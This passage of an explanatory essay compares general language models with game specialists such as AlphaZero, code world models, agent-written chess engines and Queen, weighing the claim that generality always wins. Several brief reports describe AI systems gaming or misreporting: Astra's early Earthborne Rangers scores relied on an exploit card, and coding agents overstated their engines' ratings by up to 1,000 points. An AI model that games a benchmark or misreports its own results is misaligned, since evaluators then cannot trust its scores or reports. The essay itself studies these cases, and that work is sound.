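ARC Prize reports Astra's action counts only relative to people's, but the human counts give an idea of the scale. In one public game, the human baseline is under five actions for the first level and about 50 for the sixth. If Astra reduced that count by its average proportion, it would need about 24 actions for the sixth level. Whole games can take hundreds of actions.

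| System | What it learned | Experience of that task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | One ARC-AGI-3 game | Roughly tens to hundreds of actions |
| Programs in the 2025 preview contest | One early ARC-AGI-3 game | Up to 96,000 actions |
| Swift | One drone-racing track | 100 million steps |
| AlphaZero | Chess | 44 million games |
| MuZero | One Atari game | 20 billion frames |

The second row is the closest to a direct comparison, because those programs also had to learn ARC-AGI-3 games. The limit of 96,000 comes from *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). The winner, from the research group Tufa Labs, trained a small network during play to predict which actions would change the screen, so it made fewer useless moves. It scored 12.58% under the preview's rules. Programs built for the contest have since improved greatly. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won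 the 2026 contest with 72.56%, though on different hidden games from Astra's.

The achievements in the other rows are very different. The foundation designed its games so that a person could finish one in about 20 minutes. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after 44 million games, while Astra became about as good as a capable newcomer at a much simpler game after a few hundred actions.

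AlphaZero began with random weights, whereas Astra had already learned from an enormous amount of text, images and code, including descriptions of countless games and programs that play them. It could already recognize a maze and test a guess when it started a new game. Counting only its actions in that game leaves out this earlier learning, just as counting only the human players' actions leaves out their years of experience with objects and probably with video games. But Astra's developers pretrained it once and can use the result for every new game, whereas AlphaZero's developers have to repeat most of the training each time.

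Astra may also have practised on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could generate millions of puzzles like those in the earlier ARC tests, check the solutions automatically and train a model on them. The foundation believes that something like this happened, whether or not the developers intended it, and reports that Gemini 3 used the earlier tests' numbering of colours in its reasoning although the prompt didn't mention it. Hiding the games stops a model from memorising their solutions but not from practising on similar ones. A rise from 0.5% to 99.9% in six months could come from such practice, from better general reasoning or from both. A model with this practice would still have to discover the rules of each hidden game, but it might not learn other kinds of games as quickly.

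### Earthborne Rangers

Earthborne Rangers is a long, little-known board game, played mostly with cards, in which the player explores a wilderness. The research organisation Epoch AI gives models the rulebook and has them play the opening part repeatedly while taking notes. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours and offers 21 objectives. Only the last few playthroughs count, so a model can use the earlier ones to experiment.

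Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 playthroughs. All three stayed far below an experienced player's 20 objectives.

Much of the problem was fatigue, the game's version of damage, which removes cards from the player's deck. A day in the game ends when the deck is empty. The expert took 0.6 points of fatigue per round, which allows about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 and got fewer than 8 rounds, while random play took 3.5 and got about 5. The models also tried few decks, although the best may allow twice the score of the worst. A strategy guide by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

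These results are now out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, frontier models since GPT-6 Astra have performed better on average than the median human, and occasionally as well as the best. Epoch AI compared them with only 13 people, recruited through its staff's contacts, but these players had up to ten playthroughs to learn the game, which makes them a tougher standard than first-time players. Astra's first high scores relied on a card that let it avoid much of the game's difficulty, a trick the best human player had also found. Epoch AI then banned the card, and Astra's published score comes from games without it.

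Newer models also learn from practice. Epoch AI measures this by comparing a model's score after ten playthroughs with its score after two. In July the difference was about zero or negative. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 has since gained five objectives, and other leading models have gained two or three. But Epoch AI stopped running 18 playthroughs because the extra ones had little effect. Models can evidently learn something useful from their own notes, but they don't yet show the long, steady improvement that specialists get from self-play.

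### Small puzzles and deep games

GPT-6 Astra is still only a strong amateur at chess, far below Stockfish. This is compatible with its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 because the two tests set very different standards. A score of 100% means matching the efficiency of the median successful player on a first attempt. The chess equivalent would be playing as well as a capable person who had learned the game that day, which GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct could already do in 2023.

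ARC-AGI-3 games and chess are also difficult for different reasons. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the hard part is discovering the rules and the goal. Some games contain guards or other moving enemies, but these follow fixed rules, so a plan that works once will work again. The player can also restart a level after a mistake. Chess players know the rules from the start, but they must choose among an enormous number of possible continuations while an opponent looks for the most damaging reply, and one bad move can lose the game. Discovering rules quickly is little help with this. ARC Prize likewise notes that its games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, and it doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

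A more direct comparison would use a new two-player game as deep as chess. Researchers could compare a language model with a system trained by AlphaZero's method after each had played ten, ten thousand and ten million games. The language model would very probably lead after ten games. By ten million, the AlphaZero-style system would probably be far ahead, unless the language model could also update its weights from its own play or write a strong program to play for it.

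## General models that write or contain a specialist

When GPT-6 Astra wrote a route planner for a maze game, a generalist produced a specialist in the middle of a test. Who gets the credit for such a result depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, just as it does when a model asks Stockfish for its moves. There are three common arrangements:

- **Calling an engine.** The model sends a position to a program that other people built and receives a move or an evaluation. The skill existed before the model got involved.
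- **Writing an engine.** The model produces a new program, which may be a simulator of the rules or a complete player. The controllers and training programs that language models wrote in Anthropic's robot experiments are also of this type.
- **Building an engine in.** Developers connect an engine's neural network to a language model, and the two work as one network.

### How a code world model works

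A code world model is a program, written by a language model, that simulates a game's rules so that a search algorithm can play it. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write such programs for ten two-player games. They invented four of the games themselves, so no code for them could have been in Gemini's training data. The method has four steps:

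1. **Record sample games.** The agent plays five games with random moves and records the position, the legal moves and the rewards at every turn.
2. **Write the program.** Gemini receives the rules in English along with the recordings. It writes Python functions that list the legal moves, carry out a move, detect the end of the game and report the result.
3. **Test and repair.** Every recorded turn becomes a set of automatic tests. If a Connect Four disc landed in the bottom row of column 4, the program must produce the same board from the same move. When a test fails, Gemini sees the error and writes a new version. The process keeps older versions in case a repair makes things worse, and it stops when all tests pass or after 500 attempts.
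4. **Search.** Monte Carlo tree search uses the program to look ahead, with 1,000 simulations per move. It has no trained network to evaluate positions. It usually plays ten random games from each new position and averages the results, though in two of the games a scoring function that Gemini had written worked better.

Gemini takes no part once play begins. It contributed the rules and sometimes a scoring function, while the researchers contributed the search algorithm.

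Connect Four took two calls to Gemini on average, generalised chess (a small invented variant) about five, and backgammon about 17. Gin rummy used up all 500 attempts, and its program got only 75% of the test transitions right. Lehrach and colleagues suspect that gin rummy's multi-stage scoring was too intricate to reconstruct from a few games.

Card games need one more function because the opponent's cards are hidden. In a poker game with only a jack, a queen and a king, a player who holds the king knows that the opponent has the jack or the queen. Gemini writes a function that generates complete deals consistent with what the player has seen, and the search tries many of them. To test the function, the system runs each deal through the simulator and checks that the player would have seen the same things.

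The work described above relied on a leading model and repeated repairs. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion weights to write simulators without the repair loop. Training improved the model's programs, but games with hidden information remained difficult.

### Results against the same model

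Gemini 2.5 Pro also played the games directly, choosing each move itself. It had the same rules and sample games as the code world model. The table combines 100 games as first player and 100 as second, from the side of the code world model:

| Game | Invented for the study | Won | Drawn | Lost | Wins by forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | No | 200 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Backgammon | No | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
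| Tic-tac-toe | No | 5 | 195 | 0 | 0 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe | Yes | 182 | 1 | 17 | 0 |
| Generalised chess | Yes | 200 | 0 | 0 | 189 |
| Quadranto | Yes | 166 | 8 | 26 | 16 |
| Hand of War | Yes | 68 | 14 | 118 | 16 |

Players received no list of legal moves and forfeited the game if they tried an illegal one. The perfect scores in backgammon and generalised chess therefore mainly show that Gemini had trouble producing legal moves. Connect Four and generalised tic-tac-toe are much stronger evidence that the code world model played better, because nearly all of those games ended without a forfeit.

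The other three games are scored in points rather than wins. The code world model clearly outperformed Gemini at Bargaining, with average payoffs of 8.9 to 3.3 in one seat and 8.8 to 4.7 in the other. Results at Leduc poker, a small poker game, varied too much to show a clear winner. The code world model won at gin rummy only because Gemini forfeited at least 99% of the games. Against a search that used the true rules, the faulty gin rummy program forfeited 94% of its games.

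Lehrach and colleagues count nine of the ten games as wins or ties for their method. The exception is Hand of War, where the code world model forfeited 50 of the 118 games it lost. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model, and its successors play chess far better without help, so the margins would probably be smaller today.

### Perfect test scores and lost games

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) repeated the Connect Four experiment with newer, smaller models. With GPT-5.4 mini, the code world model won 29 games and lost one against GPT-5.4 mini playing directly. With GPT-5 nano, it won all 30. GPT-5.4 mini made no illegal moves, so forfeits can't explain its defeats. The comparison cost about 14 cents per model. Both models wrote a correct simulator on the first attempt, probably because they already knew the game.

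The replication also found a weakness in the testing step. Aguilar Martín took the generalised chess game from the original study, which ends when a player captures the enemy general, and added a tiebreak. If both generals survive for 100 moves in total, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decides about half the games between competent players but only about 2.5% of random games, because random players usually lose a general first.

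A simulator without the tiebreak can pass every test if no sample game happens to need it. A search that uses this simulator treats a long game as a draw, so it has no reason to keep an extra piece. Over 2,400 games against a search with the true rules, it scored 40.4%, counting draws as half. Two searches with the true rules split the points almost evenly. The simulator was right about more than 98% of the positions its own search visited, but its errors came in positions that decided the game.

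The expected harm from such an omission is

harm = c · (1 − r)^N

where c is the loss in playing score from leaving the rule out, r is the share of random games in which the rule matters, and N is the number of sample games. The second factor is the probability that none of the samples reveals the rule. With r = 0.0253 and 40 sample games, it is 36%. The measured loss c was 0.091, so the expected harm is about 0.033, or 3.3 percentage points. With 200 sample games, the probability of missing the rule falls to 0.6%.

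For this experiment, Aguilar Martín left the tiebreak out of the written rules as well. GPT-5.4 mini wrote 20 simulators, and the nine that passed all their tests scored 34.5%. When the written rules were complete, all 20 passed and scored 47.1%. The faulty simulators failed on sample games that showed the tiebreak, but the model never worked out the missing rule from those games. These models translated rules into code and did not discover new ones. GPT-5.4 also scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, so models that can discover rules, such as Astra, might do better.

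Tests that use only random games can miss faults, and the obvious remedy is to include games between competent players. In a small hidden-information game that Aguilar Martín built to show the problem, a faulty program passed all 8,156 checks on random games and then lost every game it played. Replacing just one of the 2,000 random games with a game by a competent player exposed the fault.

An error of this kind may also explain an odd backgammon result in the original study. Lehrach and colleagues say their written simulators are a match for the true rules in all five games without hidden information. Their detailed results support this for Connect Four, where a search using the written rules won 97 games and lost 103 against a search using the true ones. At backgammon, the search using the written rules won 15 and lost 185, although the simulator had predicted 99.9% of test transitions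 correctly.

### Chess engines written by coding agents

In a code world model, people supply the search, but a coding agent can write that too. For *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex produce 34 chess engines between February and April 2026. The main set of 29, written from scratch, covers 17 programming languages, including Java, Rust, Python, SQL, COBOL, the typesetting language LaTeX, and Brainfuck, a deliberately awkward language with eight commands.

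Acher told the agents which language to use and sometimes asked for a stronger engine, but he didn't suggest algorithms. The agents chose alpha-beta search and other standard techniques that their training text presumably described. To rate the engines, Acher and Jézéquel had them play five reference programs of known strength. They calculated costs at one price per token for both agents:

| Language | Agent | Agent's own estimate | Independent rating | Cost |
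|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | Claude Code | 2212 | 2096 ± 132 | $2 |
| Rust | Claude Code | 1879 | 1989 ± 105 | $103 |
| Ruby | Claude Code | 1840 | 1753 ± 55 | $48 |
| C++ | Codex | 2087 | 1709 ± 111 | $114 |
| Python | Codex | 1800 | 1616 ± 55 | $40 |
| Assembly | Codex | 2481 | 1403 ± 196 | $66 |
| COBOL | Codex | 1600–1700 | 1365 ± 80 | $474 |

The strongest engine took three prompts and was one of the cheapest. Most languages had only one or two attempts, so luck could explain much of this. The strongest engine is still very roughly 1,500 points below Stockfish, even allowing for the different rating lists. Yet the model family that wrote it plays chess poorly. Claude Opus 4.5 came near the bottom of the Game Arena chess ranking a few months earlier.

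Speed accounts for some of the differences between languages. Codex translated the best Java engine into Rust, where it was rated 1922, and into COBOL, where it was rated 1404. The design was the same, but a slower program examines fewer positions in the same time. Speed alone isn't sufficient, though. The faster C engine searched 4.2 million positions a second, but neither C engine was rated above 1440, well below the best Ruby engine, which searched about 20,000 positions a second.

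The agents usually tested an engine in a few very fast games and then overestimated its rating, by more than 1,000 points in the case of the assembly engine. As a result, they also misjudged which changes had helped and when to stop.

Some agents relied on existing chess libraries instead of writing the whole engine themselves. When Acher asked Codex for an engine in CSS, a language for styling web pages, early drafts used CSS only to draw the board and left the chess to a Python library. Codex also wrote the search and evaluation for a Rust engine but took the board and move rules from a library. Using a library is normal programming practice, but it changes what the result shows about the agent. Acher and Jézéquel had to read the code to find these cases, because the games alone wouldn't have revealed them.

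### Giving a language model access to an engine's network

A general model that calls an engine usually reads the engine's answer as text, which omits most of what the engine's network has computed. Harini S I, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, measured the effect of this omission. They trained a general language model, Qwen3, to consult a Leela network. In one version, Qwen3 received a short text with Leela's top moves and their probabilities and values. In the other, called LLAMIA, it also received 32 tokens computed from the numbers inside Leela's network. The training was otherwise the same.

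| Version, all with 14 billion weights | Human moves predicted | Ranking puzzles by interest | Commentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No engine | 34% | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Leela's text | 45% | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Leela's text and internal numbers | 53% | 0.52 | 0.75 |

The middle column shows the correlation with how interesting chess players found the puzzles, and the last shows a quality score from another language model. Direct access helped on every task. A control version with 32 tokens from an ordinary board encoder predicted only 39% of human moves, so the extra tokens alone don't explain the improvement.

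These tasks don't measure playing strength. The text was also brief, and fuller text might have closed part of the gap. Some of what it left out, such as the probabilities of all the other legal moves, would have been easy to include. Harini S I and colleagues found a similar advantage of about ten percentage points when they used KataGo's network to predict human moves in Go.

### Queen

*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, October 2026) presents Queen, which applies the same idea to strong play. Queen combines SmolLM3, a general language model with 3 billion weights, and a Leela network with 240 million. About 470 million further weights connect the two. Given a position, Queen writes an analysis in English and then names its move.

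The bridge uses cross-attention, which lets one network draw on the internal state of another. At 16 points inside the language model, each text token gathers information from Leela's 64 square tokens:

new state = old state + tanh(α) · Σ_j a_j v_j

Here v_j is the information from square j, and a_j is a weight that depends on how relevant the square is to the text token. The weights add up to 1. The gate α starts at 0, and since tanh(0) = 0, the bridge has no effect at first. Training then opens the gate gradually, so the language model keeps working while it learns to use the new input.

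The Princeton team first trained the bridge on questions with checkable answers, such as which piece stands on a square or which captures would be possible after a given series of moves. By the end, Queen answered at least 96% of each type correctly. The team then fine-tuned it on 8,402 analyses by GPT-5.6 Sol. This first version had a rating of 1782.

Seven rounds of further training followed, each with these steps:

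1. The current model analyses a position and proposes three moves.
2. It analyses the position after each of those moves.
3. Another language model, Qwen3.8, combines the three later analyses into one analysis of the original position.
4. The model trains on the combined analysis, so that next time it can write something similar in one attempt.

This resembles AlphaZero's training, in which a network learns to reproduce the results of a search. The successive ratings were 1782, 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and 2697.

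Queen had help from Stockfish, which replaced the worst of the three proposed moves with its own choice if all three were bad. Stockfish also identified mistakes in the later analyses, supplied the numerical evaluations, and rejected combined analyses whose main line was no improvement. The training therefore relied a good deal on Stockfish as well as Leela.

Bhaskar and colleagues rated Queen and several other models against the same eight engine opponents, on a scale tied to Lichess:

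| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Median grandmaster (Lichess blitz) | 2730 |
| Queen | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high effort | 1822 |

Each model played only 32 games, so the ratings could easily be off by 100 points. Queen's lead of almost 500 points over Gemini is too large to be luck, but luck could explain the ups and downs between its later rounds. GPT-5.6 Sol's rating is nearly 500 points higher than on the November ladder, which used a different prompt and different opponents.

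Queen is still weaker than the Leela network inside it. The Princeton team attributes this to the difficulty of putting the network's knowledge into words. But Queen can explain its moves, which Leela can't. The explanations are fluent but often misuse chess concepts, for example by calling a move a fork when it attacks only one piece. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, gave Queen's explanations 2.76 out of 5 for conceptual accuracy and its own 3.61.

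By the definitions used here, Queen is a chess specialist that produces English text. The team trained the language model's weights on chess during the seven rounds and evaluated only its chess, so nobody knows how much of its general ability it kept.

### Which part deserves the credit

People can read these results as evidence for generality, for search, or for both. The case for generality rests mainly on the invented games. No program for Quadranto existed, and one general model produced a working simulator from a description and five sample games. AlphaZero's method would have needed a programmer to write the simulator first, and then a long period of self-play. The coding agents also wrote the search.

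Supporters of search can point to Connect Four, where Gemini 2.5 Pro programmed the rules but lost all 200 games to its own program. Both used the same rules, but only the program searched systematically. The search algorithm is also much older than language models and works just as well with rules that a person has programmed.

Removing or replacing one part at a time separates these explanations better than argument does:

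| System and measure | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code world model, Connect Four wins in 200 games against Gemini | Trained policy in place of search | 200 | 94 |
| Queen's first version, rating | Leela network removed | 1782 | 514 or lower |
| Queen's first version, rating | Leela kept, but no training on board questions | 1782 | 514 or lower |
| Queen after three rounds, rating | First analyses from templates, not GPT-5.6 Sol | 2346 | 2497 |
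| LLAMIA, human moves predicted | Leela removed | 53% | 34% |

In Connect Four, the advantage disappeared without the search. Lehrach and colleagues trained the replacement policy in the same simulator, but only against random opponents, so a better policy might have kept some of the lead. Replacing Gemini's simulator with the true rules made almost no difference, as the 97–103 result shows. Gemini therefore did a programmer's job, which is very useful for a game that nobody has programmed but adds little in Connect Four, which people programmed long ago.

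Code world models need both their general and specialist parts, and any division of the credit between them is a convention. Suppose a system wins 90% of its games with both parts and 10% if either or both are missing. Removing either part lowers the win rate by 80 percentage points, so the two losses add up to 160 points, although the parts together added only 80.

By contrast, the first version of Queen lost all 32 games without the Leela network. Its rating of 514 is the figure the scale gives to a player that never scores. Novaknown's description of a fall from 2697 to 514 is misleading, because the researchers removed the network from the version rated 1782 and didn't repeat the seven rounds without it. The language model also lost every game when it had Leela but hadn't learned to read its output. GPT-5.6 Sol's general knowledge wasn't needed, as analyses from fixed templates gave a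 better start.

Queen's strength therefore comes mostly from specialists. Queen gets its analysis of the position from Leela, and Stockfish corrected its training. Bhaskar and colleagues argue that Queen doesn't merely copy Leela, because it chose a different move in 54% of 1,000 test positions. But they picked positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, where choosing a different one makes little difference. A better test would be whether Queen ever finds the only good move in a position when Leela misses it.

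The engines written by coding agents are the best evidence for generality here, because the agents wrote both the rules and the search. Chess is a favourable case, however, since people have published chess programs and explained their techniques for decades. In a stricter test, an agent would write a complete player for a newly invented game, once with a search algorithm supplied and once without. If the two players were equally strong, researchers could credit the agent with the search as well as the rules.

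## The claim that generality always wins, premise by premise

A language model that plays chess badly can write a chess engine that plays fairly well, so it is tempting to conclude that general models win in the end. Someone who says so may mean any of four things:

- The strong claim: one general model, with no help from other programs, will beat every specialist at its own task.
- The methods claim: general learning methods beat knowledge that people build in by hand.
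- The tools claim: a general model that is free to write and use other programs will match any specialist.
- The market claim: general models will replace specialists in everyday use, whichever performs better.

### Who has made each claim

Few people say outright that generality always wins. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, comes close in an interview quoted in *Decoding DeepMind's Vision*, where he describes an "omni-model" that would do everything "to the same quality level" as today's specialised models. That is an aim more than a forecast, and a model that matched every specialist still wouldn't beat them. Nando de Freitas expressed a similar view in 2022 when he said it was "all about scale now", but he was talking about the route to AGI, not chess engines.

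*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the best-known case for the methods claim. Sutton argues that available computing power hardly changes during a single research project, so building in expert knowledge is a good way to improve a program. Over a slightly longer period, computing becomes much cheaper, and methods that can use more of it, such as search and learning, overtake the rest. He adds that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program, making it harder to scale up later.

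The tools claim has an early form in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary, Bostrom distinguishes what a system can do directly from what it can do indirectly. Different kinds of superintelligence are good at different tasks, but each could eventually produce the others, so their "indirect reach" is the same. Similarly, a model that plays chess poorly could reach a high standard by building an engine. But Bostrom was writing about systems far beyond human ability, and the engines that coding agents wrote in early 2026 were very roughly 1,500 points below Stockfish. The claim is trivially true if the model may download Stockfish.

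The market claim is mostly about cost and convenience. In *Why I Believe in SOTA Models Over Custom Ones* ("SOTA" means state of the art), Miessler (2026) expects general models to get cheaper rather than specialised models to get narrower. He argues that even a small task, such as labelling emails, draws on far more knowledge than it seems to. *Is there a sound argument for generality in AI*, a LessWrong post, suggests that one general system may be more efficient than maintaining a full set of narrow ones. The company Samaya AI predicts that specialised systems will handle most well-defined, valuable work, contrary to what it describes as a prevalent belief that a few large general models will power all significant AI products. General models could win the market without being the best at any task, because many buyers will accept a less capable model if it is more convenient.

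### AlphaZero and the bitter lesson

Sutton's main examples come from games. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of chess. In Go, researchers spent years trying to avoid search by using human knowledge, and progress came when others applied search and self-play at scale. In speech recognition, statistical methods also beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract in the 1970s.

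AlphaZero fits this pattern very well, since it beat a version of Stockfish that still relied on hand-written evaluation. Stockfish's later switch to a neural network also supports the methods claim.

None of this supports the strong claim. IBM's Deep Blue, which played Kasparov, used special hardware and could only play chess. AlphaZero's three victories came from three separate networks, and as Plaat notes, a network trained for chess can't play Go well. Leela Chess Zero, which uses AlphaZero's method, is still far stronger at chess than any unaided general model. AlphaZero therefore supports the case for general methods, but so far it is evidence against general players.

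Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, draw the same distinction. They accept Sutton's argument but still favour specialists. Their example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. As computing power grows, its developers will need to know less about proteins, but the system will still benefit from concentrating on them.

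### Do skills transfer to the task?

The strong claim depends on four premises. Skills learned elsewhere must transfer to the specialist's task, greater scale must keep raising performance on it, the general model must be able to acquire the specialist's advantages, and the resources needed for each decision must not matter. Since the claim covers every specialist, a single task where one premise fails may be enough to refute it.

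The best evidence for transfer comes from mathematics. In May 2026 a general model from OpenAI solved a famous problem about points in a plane by using ideas from algebraic number theory, a distant field. A program limited to plane geometry couldn't have found that proof. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Hassabis said that training language models to write code can improve their general reasoning, though he wanted much more evidence of this.

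Games provide most of the evidence against it. GPT-5.5 is far more capable than GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct at most things, but its chess rating is over 1,100 points lower. *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* describes improving these models' knowledge as piecemeal and laborious, as we would expect if each skill needed its own data.

Defenders can reply that transfer arrives late, since the models of autumn 2026 are much better at both chess and robot control. This would be convincing if the models had improved without training on those tasks, but the companies don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to check. On present evidence, transfer is real but uneven. It seems strongest for problems a model can work through in writing and weakest for fast control and precise calculation of many variations.

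### Does scale keep raising performance?

Programming contests show how far scale can go. For *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI tested several of its models in simulated contests from CodeForces, a site where strong programmers compete. GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training, was rated 808. o1-preview reached 1258, o1 1673, and an early version of o3 2724, better than 99.8% of competitors. The main change was more reinforcement learning, along with more computation for each answer.

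The same spending might not raise a model's rating at chess. The o-series learned from problems whose answers a computer could check, which presumably included many programming problems. In Ruoss and colleagues' chess networks, each doubling in size was already adding less than the one before. Stockfish also keeps improving, so a general model has to improve faster, and for long enough to close the gap.

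The usual answer is that general models have vastly larger budgets than a volunteer chess project. A larger budget helps only if other training transfers to chess or the developers train on chess directly. Where transfer fails, it therefore can't support the strong claim unless developers are willing to add data for one task after another.

### Can a general model absorb the specialist's advantages?

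OpenAI's report also contains the strongest case for absorption. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, OpenAI built a specialist called o1-ioi. It trained o1 further on hard programming problems, then added a procedure that people had designed:

1. Split each problem into its subtasks and generate 10,000 programs for each one.
2. Have the model write code that produces 256 random test inputs.
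3. Group together the programs that give the same outputs on all of them.
4. Rank the groups using a learned score and the results of tests, then submit up to 50 programs.

OpenAI later gave o3 the same six problems without this procedure. It generated about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation.

| System | CodeForces rating | IOI 2024 score, 50 submissions |
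|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | – |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | – |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that failed public tests | 2092 | – |
| o1-ioi, full procedure | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 396 |

A gold medal needed about 360 points. During training, o3 had learned on its own to check a fast program by writing a slow but simple one and comparing their outputs. It had thus learned to do part of what the engineers had built for o1-ioi.

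The comparison was uneven, however, because OpenAI had given o3 far more training than o1, and the version that took the IOI test also had more recent data. Comparing o1 with o1-ioi is fairer because they share a starting point, and there specialising added 541 rating points. Specialising still appears worthwhile. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a model and procedure built specifically for IOI 2026, which beat the highest human score. A plausible pattern is that each new general model overtakes the previous specialist, and developers then turn the new model into a better specialist.

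A chess engine's advantage is harder for a generalist to acquire because it consists largely of speed. A language model that writes 100 tokens a second and needs 20 to consider a position would examine five positions a second, while Stockfish on the fastest hardware examines 500 million. A network can learn some of the results of search in advance, but the largest one Ruoss and colleagues trained still finished 412 Elo points below the Stockfish configuration that supplied its training data.

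Language models also make poor use of the few positions they do consider. In an April 2026 interview transcribed in StationLM's *How to Build the Future* (2026), Hassabis says he has played chess against Gemini and read its reasoning. Gemini sometimes considers a move, identifies it as a blunder, fails to find a better one and plays it anyway. He thinks one or two changes might fix such gaps. That may well be right, and it would help, but the model would still consider only about five positions rather than 500 million.

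### Does the cost of each decision matter?

The cost of computation hardly matters for some tasks, such as solving a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for 80 years. General models are also becoming cheaper. In the same interview, Hassabis says that within six months to a year of a leading model's release, very small models have its abilities. Developers do this by distillation, which is training a small network to imitate a large one.

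In a timed contest, however, speed is part of the skill. A chess player who runs out of time loses, and a drone that reacts late hits a gate. Faster chips don't remove a general model's speed disadvantage, because the specialist can use them too. If the general model needs a million times as much computation per decision, it still will when hardware is ten times faster. Distillation can reduce the ratio, but distilling only what one task needs produces a specialist.

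A better reply is that a slower player is at less of a disadvantage when there is plenty of time per move, because each doubling of Stockfish's thinking time gains it fewer points as searches get longer. That makes the strong claim more plausible for correspondence chess, where players have days to move, than for blitz. It doesn't help the claim in drone racing, where the drone keeps moving while the controller computes.

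### The optimisation argument

There is also a general argument that a generalist can't come out ahead. Write J₁(θ) for the score on one task, say chess, of a network with weights θ. Let θ_G be the weights that give the best average over many tasks, including chess. Then

max J₁(θ) ≥ J₁(θ_G)

where the maximum is over all possible weights for the same network. The proof takes one line. The best generalist is one of the networks in the comparison, so the best chess player among them is at least as good at chess.

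Suppose there are only three candidates. The first scores 95 at chess and 20 at writing essays, the second scores 90 and 85, and the third scores 60 and 95. The second has the best average, 87.5, so a developer who wants a generalist should choose it, but one who cares only about chess should choose the first.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue more broadly that a system that concentrates finite resources on a few tasks should beat one that spreads them over many. They compare this with evolution, where a generalist organism has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any of them. They also point to negative transfer between tasks, and conclude that we should use different AI systems to predict protein structures and fold laundry.

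The inequality allows a tie, though, and a tie may be easier to reach than the evolutionary comparison suggests. A very large model could contain a complete chess network and use it only for chess positions, which would take more memory but hardly more computation per move. Many language models already send different inputs to different parts of the network. Goldfeder and colleagues reasonably describe this as specialisation inside the model, but the whole is still one system with one set of weights. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that a generalist will beat the best possible specialist, but a weaker reason to think the generalist must be much worse.

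More seriously, the argument assumes that developers can find the best weights for the task, which they can't do with little data. Suppose a robot has to learn how hard to grip a new kind of cup, and each attempt gives a reading of the right force that is typically off by 10 units. The average of n readings then has an expected squared error of 100/n. The developers also know the right force for other cups very precisely, and it is 2 units away from the right force for this one. Using that force for the new cup gives a squared error of 4.

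| Attempts with the new cup | Error using only those attempts | Error copying the other cups |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 4 |
| 25 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 4 |

A robot that uses experience with other cups does much better after five attempts than one that learns only from the new cup, but much worse after 1,000 unless it also learns from the new cup. Robot policies show the same pattern. Physical Intelligence's pretrained π0 clearly beat policies trained from scratch after one hour of demonstrations but not after five.

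A specialist can also benefit from training on other tasks. Its developers can start with a generally trained network, train it further on the one task, and ignore any damage to its other skills, as OpenAI did to make o1-ioi. Scarce data is therefore a strong reason to start with general training, but a weak reason to keep the finished system general.

The argument also assumes that competitors have equal resources, which they rarely do. A company may spend a hundred times as much on a general model as anyone spends on a specialist. For example, o3 beat the specialist o1-ioi after much more training. Even with ample data and equal budgets, training can settle on a mediocre solution, and practice on other tasks may help it find a better one. The inequality therefore applies to the best possible systems, but not necessarily to the ones people have built.

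Goldfeder and colleagues report an objection from Hassabis and Elon Musk, who say that the human brain is general because, given enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything a computer can compute. Even if this is true, it doesn't affect the inequality, because being able to learn every task eventually doesn't mean being the best at each one on a fixed budget.

### What no-free-lunch theorems leave open

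Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems, mathematical results from the 1990s. According to the best-known one, every learning method has the same accuracy on unseen examples, averaged over all possible problems.

For example, suppose four emails are each either spam or not, so there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label them. A program is given the correct labels for three and has to guess the fourth. Only two of the 16 labellings fit those three labels, and they disagree about the fourth email. Averaged over all 16 labellings, any rule for guessing is therefore right half the time, even one that always guesses the opposite of what the evidence suggests.

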